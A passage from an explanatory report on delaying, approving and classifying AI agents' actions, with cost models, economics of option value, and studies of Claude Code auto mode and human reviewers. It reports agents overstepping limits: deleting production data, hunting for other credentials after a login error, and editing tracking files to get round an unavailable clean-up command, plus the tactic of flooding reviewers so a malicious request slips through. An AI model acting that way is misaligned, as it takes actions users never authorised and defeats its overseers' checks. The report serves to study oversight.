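| Loss from a wrong risky action | $1,000 | below $100 |
| Cost of waiting | $1 a minute | above $10 a minute |

The delay is still worthwhile if any one assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, but it may not be if several are wrong by less, because the errors multiply. If the chance of a mistake, the catch rate and the loss are each 2.5 times too high, the delay saves only 32 cents per risky action, which is less than it costs.

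The 67% figure is much more sensitive. If a wrong ordinary action lost $20 instead of $5, the selective delay would keep only 34% of the blanket delay's benefit. The selective delay would still be better, because the blanket delay would cost $100 to save $29.80. The case for selective delays therefore depends more on how much waiting they avoid than on how much protection they keep.

Delaying ordinary actions as well as risky ones is worthwhile when waiting costs less than 5 cents a minute, or $3 an hour. An overnight job with seven hours to spare could meet that condition, since 200 delays of 30 seconds add only 100 minutes. If an automatic monitor is cheap enough to run on every action, delaying every action may be the right choice for that job.

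The same comparison determines the best length for a delay. If each additional 30 seconds catches half of the remaining errors, the first 30 seconds of delaying a risky action save $5, and the next three periods save $2.50, $1.25 and about 63 cents. A fifth period would save only 31 cents and cost 50 cents, so the delay should last two minutes.

A busy reviewer may need much longer. In the earlier queueing example, a delay had to last about 13 minutes for one person to finish 95% of reviews in time. At $1 a minute, that costs $13 per risky action, while even a perfect reviewer would save only $10. Releasing harmless actions as soon as the reviewer has checked them cuts the average wait to about four minutes. Adding two minutes of the reviewer's time at the same rate brings the cost to about $6, so the delay is worthwhile if the reviewer catches roughly two errors in three.

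### Five premises

The example simply assumes that two actions are risky and that the software knows which two. The general argument for selective delays needs five premises:

1. Most lasting loss comes from a small share of actions.
2. Software can recognise those actions before they run.
3. A delay gives someone a real chance to stop a mistaken one.
4. People notice errors in the other actions and can undo them cheaply.
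5. Harm seldom builds up from steps that each look harmless.

If all five hold, delaying only the risky actions keeps much of the protection of delaying every action, at a small part of the cost. But there is a serious objection to each of the five.

### How concentrated the losses are

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which suggests that few actions cause lasting loss. But Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and they don't treat reversibility as a substitute for severity. If an agent postpones a patient's urgent appointment by a month, the patient may get sicker before the clinic notices and restores the original date.

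The decision rule already counts such harm. Counting it lengthens the list of risky actions, but the list can still be short compared with everything an agent does.

For some agents, many actions would count as risky. Partnership on AI lists sending communications and starting financial transactions as irreversible. If an agent mostly answers customers' emails, delaying only risky actions would slow it nearly as much as delaying everything. To avoid this, the company would have to distinguish between emails, perhaps by delaying those that promise a refund but not those that confirm opening hours.

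### Whether software can recognise them

Many actions are easy to rate for reversibility in advance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of financial agents into twelve classes, from reading data to creating other agents. It rates a draft for a person as fully reversible, blocking a card as partially reversible, and a wire transfer as irreversible. Filing a suspicious activity report is also irreversible and has legal effect. A bank could decide which of these classes to delay before running the agent.

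Ratings become less reliable when the risk depends on the details of an action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had reviewers label 125 agent actions, a set weighted towards adversarial cases. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Turan concludes that there is no single correct label for software to learn.

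People probably agree more about everyday actions than about a set weighted towards hard ones. A company can also delay the doubtful cases, as long as there aren't too many. In the example, the software could delay up to 18 harmless actions by mistake before the delays cost more than they saved. If it delayed 22% of the 200 actions, including both risky ones, it would save about $11 and cost $22. Missing one risky action would halve the savings, but delaying the other would still save more than it cost.

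### Whether a delay gives anyone a chance to intervene

Nobody appears to have measured how many errors people catch during an enforced delay, so the 50% catch rate is a guess. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that studies of oversight should measure how often people detect errors and how well they intervene, because we learn little from the mere presence of an approval button. It also warns that people who oversee every tool call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds.

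Turan uses simulations to make a similar point about tired reviewers. In the model, a reviewer becomes less reliable as the software passes on more actions. As the reviewer sees more actions, safety improves at first, then declines. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests until a malicious one gets through. Turan presents these as modelling results and calls for a study of real people.

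If reviewers do tire in this way, the case for selective delays is stronger. In the example, reviewers catch half of the errors under both kinds of delay, but someone checking 200 actions is likely to catch a smaller share than someone checking two. If reviewers caught less than about a third of the errors under the blanket delay but still caught half under the selective delay, the selective delay would prevent more total loss while holding up fewer actions. Neither kind of delay helps if the reviewer is asleep or doesn't understand the action.

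Checking is also pointless if no result would change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that is about to act on remembered information that may be false. The agent can act, give up at a fixed cost, or pay for an imperfect check first. A single check is worth having only if the possible loss lies between two limits:

lower limit = cost of giving up ÷ chance of error after a warning

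upper limit = cost of giving up ÷ chance of error after an all-clear

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of actions are wrong, the check is right 90% of the time and giving up costs $10. A warning raises the chance of error to about 8%, and an all-clear lowers it to about 0.1%. If the possible loss is below $120, the agent should act even after a warning. If it is above about $8,900, the agent should give up even after an all-clear.

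The $1,000 actions in the example fall between these limits. The $5 actions fall below both and wouldn't be worth checking even if the wait were free. The most dangerous actions exceed the upper limit, so a short delay with a weak monitor isn't enough for them, and the company should block them or find a more reliable check.

### Whether people notice and undo the other errors

A selective delay lets ordinary actions run immediately, on the premise that people can repair mistakes later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when an agent makes an unverified assumption at its second step and builds later steps on it. The agent usually doesn't mention the assumption, so there is no record of it for anyone to find.

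By the time someone notices a mistake, undoing the original step may not be enough. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a local file that has already gone into a software release. Restoring the file doesn't retract the release. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that corrupted data can also trigger actions in other systems, such as bad trades by a financial system. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rollbacks will always work with agents.

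A few such cases could reverse the example's conclusion. Delaying ordinary actions is worth the cost if the average loss from a wrong one exceeds $100. If one error in fifty went unnoticed and ended up costing $5,000, and the rest cost $5 each, the average loss would be about $105. Delaying every action would then be worth the cost, provided the delay caught half of these errors too.

A 30-second delay probably wouldn't catch half of the errors that are hard to notice for days, because a person is unlikely to spot them before their consequences appear. Many hidden errors also have to pass through a risky action before they do serious damage. A wrong figure in a draft invoice does little harm until the agent sends the invoice. A selective delay would hold the invoice at that step, but the reviewer would catch the error only by checking the figures as well as the decision to send. This argument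 is weaker when the error spreads through systems that the delay doesn't cover, as in Vanlightly's example of corrupted data.

### Whether harm builds up from harmless-looking steps

Some harm comes from a combination of actions rather than from any one risky action, as in the earlier cases of the two deleted backups and the fifty agents placing orders at once. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that several agents together can have capabilities that none of them has alone, so it recommends testing the whole system.

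In the example, even if the blanket delay caught half the harm from combinations, that harm would have to average about $188 per task before the blanket delay became better than the selective one. One task in a hundred losing about $19,000 could produce that average. A loss of that size is plausible for an agent that handles a company's money or customer records.

But delaying every action is a poor way to solve this problem. A reviewer who looks at each order separately will approve all of them, because each one is acceptable. The reviewer needs to see the running total, or what the agent has already deleted, and software can track both without delaying every step. The software can then treat any action that would push the total past a limit as risky. This works only for combinations that someone thought to track.

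### Option value

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s: whether to make an irreversible choice now or wait to learn more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) used the case of the natural environment to show that keeping a choice open can have a value of its own, and Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value.

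The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of delaying an irreversible action with a forest that a government can either clear for farming, which can't be undone, or preserve and possibly clear later. If the government waits and the forest turns out to be valuable, for example because of genetic information in its species, preserving it is worth 320 in total. If the forest turns out to have little value, preserving it is worth 60. Clearing it after waiting is worth 140 in either case.

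Suppose that both outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest immediately is worth 210. These two assumptions are added here to complete the example. Preserving the forest forever is worth 190 on average, so a government that had to decide today would clear it. If the government waits, it can preserve a valuable forest and clear a poor one, which is worth 230 on average, or 20 more than clearing the forest today.

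The general formula is:

option value = average value of choosing after learning − value of the best choice now

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this net gain from the value of learning when the forest is preserved in the meantime, which is 230 − 190 = 40 in this example. The net gain is the relevant value for agents because, without a delay, the agent acts immediately.

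Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the same reasoning to companies. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for news about prices, and should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost. An investment can therefore be worth postponing even if it would be profitable on average.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) derived a rule very close to the one for delaying agents. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will reveal a mistake times the size of that mistake. Bernanke's rule uses a single chance where the rule for agents has two, the chance that the action is wrong and the chance that someone finds out in time.

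In Bernanke's model, only possible bad news makes waiting worthwhile. An investment with a very large expected profit may still be worth postponing if the investor could soon learn that it was a mistake. The same holds for an agent's action. A database migration might be very useful if it worked, but that doesn't reduce the damage if it goes wrong. Its usefulness matters to the decision only because waiting delays the benefit.

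The economic models are an imperfect analogy for an enforced delay. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime. In the models, new information arrives by itself as prices change or scientists study the forest. When an agent's deletion is delayed, no new information arrives unless a person or monitor examines it.

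Enforced delays also differ from the economic models in what happens by default. An investor who does nothing keeps the option to invest later, but if nobody responds during an enforced delay, the action goes ahead and the option is lost. An approval prompt is closer to the models because the action waits until someone approves it. A company can therefore use option value to justify an enforced delay only if it also makes sure that someone reviews the action before the delay ends.

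A more exact parallel is the value of information, a theory that goes back to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. It weighs the benefit of reducing uncertainty before acting against the drawbacks of doing so. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses it to describe agents that stop to ask their users questions, where the drawbacks are the interruption and the added latency. Holding an action poses the same problem, and the information comes from whoever checks the action.

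### When waiting does the harm

Waiting can cause irreversible harm. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how this affects the decision whether to wait, using the example of a policy that would end a source of pollution. The policy costs $2 billion, which can't be recovered. But the pollution lasts for decades, so some of the damage from waiting is also hard to reverse.

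In Pindyck's example, the government can adopt the policy now or decide in ten years, when it will know whether the pollution is more or less harmful than expected. Waiting saves an average of $1.33 billion in policy costs and causes $1.24 billion in extra environmental damage, so waiting is slightly better. But if the pollution lasts longer, disappearing at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage from waiting rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act immediately.

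For agents, the clearest case where delay adds risk is a security fix, because attackers may use the flaw in the meantime. Yet installing a fix can break a working system, so it seems like an action that a selective delay should hold. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that figure from the security company Rapid7. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack as 63 days in 2018, minus one day by 2024, and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, which means that attacks typically began a week before the fix was released.

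Defenders are much slower. They take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cut its patching deadline to three days (Rosanes, *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026).

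A ten-minute delay would add less than 0.01% to 87 days, so these figures are an argument only against delays that turn into days because no reviewer is available. But short delays can matter during an attack. According to the headline of the Help Net Security article, attackers can pass access to one another in 22 seconds, which is shorter than a 30-second delay on an agent's attempt to shut them out.

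The decision rule can handle this if the cost of waiting includes the harm that the wait allows. Suppose a fix has a 1% chance of breaking an online shop, at a loss of $10,000, and a reviewer would catch half of such errors. Waiting for review then saves $50 on average. If leaving the flaw open overnight for ten hours carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 attack, waiting until morning costs $1,000 on average, and waiting ten minutes costs about $17. With these invented numbers, the agent should wait if a reviewer can respond within half an hour, and otherwise install the fix.

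Software can often avoid this choice by letting the agent take a temporary protective step immediately. An agent that suspects fraud can block a card, and the bank can unblock it later if the suspicion was wrong. If the block has to wait, the money may leave and the bank may never get it back. The bank should therefore delay the payment but not the block, even though both actions affect a customer and could be mistakes.

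## Checking everything, checking selectively and checking at the end

Claude Code provides the closest thing to a comparison of blanket and selective delays. It used to ask users to approve most commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second model checks the agent's actions, blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest run without a prompt.

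Neither safeguard is an enforced delay, but the comparison does show how well people check when they have to check almost everything.

### Approval rates and bypassed prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 1% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a plan is also more likely to need changes than a single command.

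Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with them bypassed, and by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered every command run through an interpreter such as Python. Such a rule is almost as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere.

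An independent survey supports this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 developers surveyed said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Those who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to say this as those who didn't (61% against 67%). The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. These are self-reports, but they give little reason to hope that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

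### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic also tested how well people check commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

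Anthropic was judging its own product, and the testers weren't working in their own code, so they had less to lose from a mistake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts. Even so, these weaknesses would have to be severe to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

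But the test doesn't show that selective checking is better than blanket checking, because auto mode both stopped fewer actions and replaced the person with a model. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts might raise their catch rate from 5% to 17%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the change of reviewer.

Auto mode and the testers both stopped 137 of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked another 800 that a tester approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. If the software had used auto mode's judgement to decide which commands to hold, and then relied on these testers to cancel them, it would have correctly held 89% of the dangerous commands but stopped only the 137 that both caught, or 13%. A selective delay can identify nearly every dangerous action and still let most of them through if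 the person checking them isn't paying attention.

### Harm and output in everyday use

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

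These percentages are rates of harm among flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including six that involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual checks for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual checking works well.

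The output figures have a similar problem. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). That may be because keen users both choose auto mode and submit more code, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value. Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is better evidence that selective checks interrupt people less, but it doesn't show how much more work gets done.

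Two customers who dislike constant prompts still accept a check on actions that other people will see. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual checks before Claude's reviews of other people's code go out. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

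### Whether fewer requests make people more careful

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares setups in which people made the final decision. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or reject every action. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones.

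People who checked everything blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions, and those who saw only the referred actions blocked 53.9%. The second group had 44% fewer prompts and spent 120 seconds on decisions instead of 142. Selective checking therefore kept about 90% of the protection and saved 16% of the decision time. The small difference in protection may be due to chance, since Yan's main tests compared each group with a third one, not with each other. In this test, the model referred every unwanted action, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

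People in the third group wrote their own rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions.

The content of prompts seems to matter more than their number. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that can look harmless out of context. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from the raw invoices. An ordinary prompt describes a file going to an approved recipient. A fuller one quotes the user's restriction and explains where the file's data came from.

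Twenty volunteers who saw the ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, while another 20 who saw the fuller prompt approved 24%. With the fuller prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a simple log, listed in time order, approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, so most of the improvement came from giving people the information, and less, if any, from arranging it well.

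| What people were checking | Unwanted requests among those shown | Unwanted requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test, ordinary prompts | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, referred actions only | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People stopped far more unwanted requests in the two studies where such requests were common, though the tasks also differed. Everyday work is more like Anthropic's test, in which almost every prompt was harmless. Mistakes can still be rare when only risky actions are held. If 1% of those actions are wrong, as in the earlier worked example, a reviewer sees 99 correct actions for every mistake.

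### Checks partway through a task

Users can also check less often by reviewing the work at intervals, or only when the agent has finished. *When Should Users Check?* began by watching eight people use agents for tasks such as booking hotels and editing images. They usually dealt with errors in four stages:

1. Confirmation: they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
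3. Correction: they told the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of them also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

The researchers turned this cycle into a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time. It assumes that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong. For each possible next check, the model adds up:

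- the time to confirm the result
- the chance that everything since the last check is right × the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step that could be the first error, its probability × (diagnosis time + redo time + expected time for the rest)

The method works backwards from the end of the task to find the best set of checks. Correction time doesn't affect where the checks go, because someone has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

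A simplified version shows when one extra check halfway through is worthwhile:

chance of an error in the first half × time to redo the second half + chance that the first error is in the second half × time to inspect the first half > time to check

Suppose a task has 16 steps, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10, all values from the paper's simulations. If each step has a 91% chance of being right, a check halfway saves about 48 seconds of inspecting and redoing on average, far more than the 10 seconds it takes. If each step has a 99% chance, it saves only about 8 seconds, so a single check at the end is better. These figures ignore the chance of further errors during the redo, but the full model gives a similar result. In its simulations, a 16-step task needed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, and only one at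 the end when accuracy was 99%.

The researchers then tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. They did each kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end.

| | Check at the end | Intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 s | 228.9 s (13.5% less) |
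| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 39 |

The other two participants had no preference. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more time in total confirming results but less time diagnosing errors and redoing work. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker, because there were fewer steps to think about.

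The 13.5% saving is probably too high for today's agents. Every task in the comparison contained an error, and extra checks can only lengthen a task without one. The extra checks added roughly 12 seconds when the error came late. If they also add 12 seconds to an error-free task, they save time overall only when more than about one task in four contains an error. The experiment also had no group that checked every step, but the researchers simulated a wide range of checking frequencies and found that both very few and very many checks made tasks longer.

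### What carries over to delays

The case for a single check at the end depends on the agent being able to redo its work. If the agent has already sent a payment to the wrong person, a check at the end comes too late. *When Should Users Check?* therefore suggests that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's accuracy.

The best time to check an agent's work may also depend on whether the goal is to save time or prevent harm. A check saves the most time when it catches an early error, but agents tend to take their consequential actions near the end of a task. For example, a delay before a final payment may prevent a serious loss without saving any rework. A long, error-prone task might therefore need both an early check on the agent's direction and a delay before the payment.

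Some of the evidence on prompts also applies to delays, but the evidence on reflexive approval doesn't apply directly. A delayed action goes ahead without a click, so users can't approve it out of habit unless they can release it early. But if a user ignores the countdown, the action runs unreviewed, just as it does when a user approves a prompt without reading it.

Yan therefore suggests short countdowns for reversible actions, so that the user can cancel an action before it runs or undo it afterwards. This is almost the opposite of a selective delay, and it makes sense when the only reviewer is an easily distracted person. If nobody answers, the action can run because someone can still undo it. For an irreversible action, a prompt or a block is safer unless the company knows that someone, or something, will check it in time.

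More time doesn't guarantee more checking either. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, although reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. Much of that extra time was probably spent in a queue. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period, so growing leniency towards all code doesn't explain the rise.

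The catch rates in Anthropic's test can replace the 50% guess in the earlier worked example, where each 30-second delay on a risky action cost 50 cents. At 13.6%, the delay would save $1.36 per action. At the 5% that testers managed after many prompts, it would save 50 cents, just enough to cover its cost. A monitor that caught 89% would save $8.90, but it might need only a second or two to decide, in which case the rest of the 30 seconds would add nothing. Long delays are mainly useful for human reviewers, so their value depends on how well those reviewers check.

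The delay also has to be long enough for reviewers to use the information they are given. In Hossain and colleagues' study, at least half of the decisions with the fuller prompt took 33 seconds or more, so a 30-second delay would have ended before people made them. If a company improved its notices without lengthening its delays, reviewers could be better informed but decide too late to cancel the action.

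Companies can measure whether anyone is checking an agent's work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Software that delays actions could occasionally hold a fake, obviously wrong action and record whether anyone cancels it. The researchers warn that employers could also use such records to monitor their staff.

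### When users switch the safeguard off

Users who are tired of approving harmless commands often can't turn off only the pointless prompts. If they bypass them all, they also lose the prompt that would have appeared before a deletion, so the friction of approving every command ends up reducing safety.

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to the misuse in 80 of them. Some of the users knew the risk and accepted it because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how much more dangerous automatic approval is, since they don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

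In the worked example, a blanket delay prevented $14.95 of losses per task and a selective delay prevented $10. If everyone kept the selective delay, the blanket delay would prevent less loss overall once more than a third of users had switched it off. Of Claude Code sessions, 25% start with prompts bypassed. If the same share of users switched off the blanket delay, it would still prevent about $11.20 of losses per task on average. This calculation assumes that the people who switch it off are typical. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review and didn't use other safeguards more often to compensate. If those developers are also the most likely to remove a delay, the protection will be missing where agents do the most on their own.

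Some people who stop approving actions still supervise the agent by interrupting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but not against a single destructive call like the one in the PocketOS incident.

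Software can also weaken a safeguard without the user's decision by treating repeated approvals as a sign that the user no longer wants to be asked. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. Likewise, a user who has released twenty held deletions early may have checked each one or may be tired of waiting, so the software shouldn't stop holding deletions on that evidence alone.

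## Sorting actions by risk, and what mistakes cost

Delaying only risky actions requires software that decides, before each action runs, whether to hold it. The software can raise a false alarm, which delays a harmless action, or miss a risky action, which then runs immediately. How often it makes these mistakes depends partly on what it examines: the tool's name, a label supplied with the tool, the details of the call, or the whole task.

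### Lists, labels and rules

The simplest method is a fixed list of tools and commands that may run immediately. Checking a list takes almost no time and always gives the same answer, but a list can describe only things like commands, file locations and web domains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file, with the product's built-in controls. An automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but when two people labelled a sample, only 35% of the automatic matches were right, so the true share is probably well under 10%. For example, the rule "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect.

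A company has less work to do when its tools come with labels. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's developer can add hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy anything, and whether it interacts with outside systems. Under the protocol's specification, companies should not rely on these hints unless they trust the developer.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and compared the results with their own registry. The two classifications differed for 118 of 481 tools. The hints gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. Some differences were unavoidable because the hints cannot express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools were classed differently.

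Many of these differences wouldn't change which tools a selective delay holds. If the software held every tool rated R2 or higher, switching from the registry to the hints would change the decision for 61 tools, adding 41 to those held and removing 20. The hints describe ten of those 20 as read-only, although the registry rates them irreversible. The registry isn't reliable either, since Sufi's own review later disagreed with about half of the ratings it checked.

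A label also covers every use of a tool, even though the same database tool might read a row or delete a table. Rules that examine a call's arguments, the details the agent fills in, can separate the two. Waghmare and Sufi's software starts from the worst effect the tool can have and lowers the risk class only if the call matches a narrow form known to be safe. Searching for dangerous words can miss risky calls. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

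The software gave the expected class in all 738 tests of these rules. But the expected answers came from the rules themselves, so the tests show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. Rules also work poorly for scripts, because a command like `python script.py` could do almost anything, depending on what is in the file. Gomes and McPeak explain that Cursor's classifier can therefore open the file first.

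### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these methods in three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions covered by a user's own narrow rules. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them in version control.
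3. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or destinations, or bypass review and affect other people's work. These rules cover more than "irreversible, costly or externally visible" actions. Turning off a log is easy to undo, for example, but it makes later mistakes harder to notice. One of Anthropic's examples resembles the PocketOS incident: an agent hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials. Delaying that search would give someone a chance to step in well before the agent deletes anything.

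The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second looks again at whatever the first stage flagged, and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms in 10,000 real calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
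| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. It clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

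In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push that overwrites the team's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A selective delay could avoid many of these misses because it doesn't require judging whether the user agreed. It could hold every force-push and let the user cancel the ones they didn't want. That would cause more false alarms, because users sometimes ask for a force-push, but each one would only make the user wait.

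### Newer figures and a harder test

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. In the summer of 2026, the safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The share of all the attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

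These results can't be compared directly with the 17% from March, because the attacks were deliberately malicious and the 52 earlier actions were an agent's honest attempts to help. Anthropic's later test with hired testers, in which auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands, used yet another set of cases. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-alarm rate with either result. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

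An independent test found much higher error rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in April 2026. The requests made the user's aim clear but didn't specify which resources the agent could touch or how much damage it could risk. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

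The second tier was part of the problem, because the classifier never checks edits to project files, and these made up 36.8% of the changes. When the usual command for cleaning up old resources wasn't available, agents often edited the files that track those resources instead, which had an equivalent effect. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in these clean-up tasks. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the others.

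Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, so auto mode's everyday miss rate is probably much lower than 81%. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on one set of actions and 31.9% on another, so a company can't assume that a classifier's published error rates will hold for its own agents. The test also shows the danger of exempting a whole type of action. A selective delay that let every project edit run immediately would have the same gap as auto mode.

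### Execute, ask or refuse

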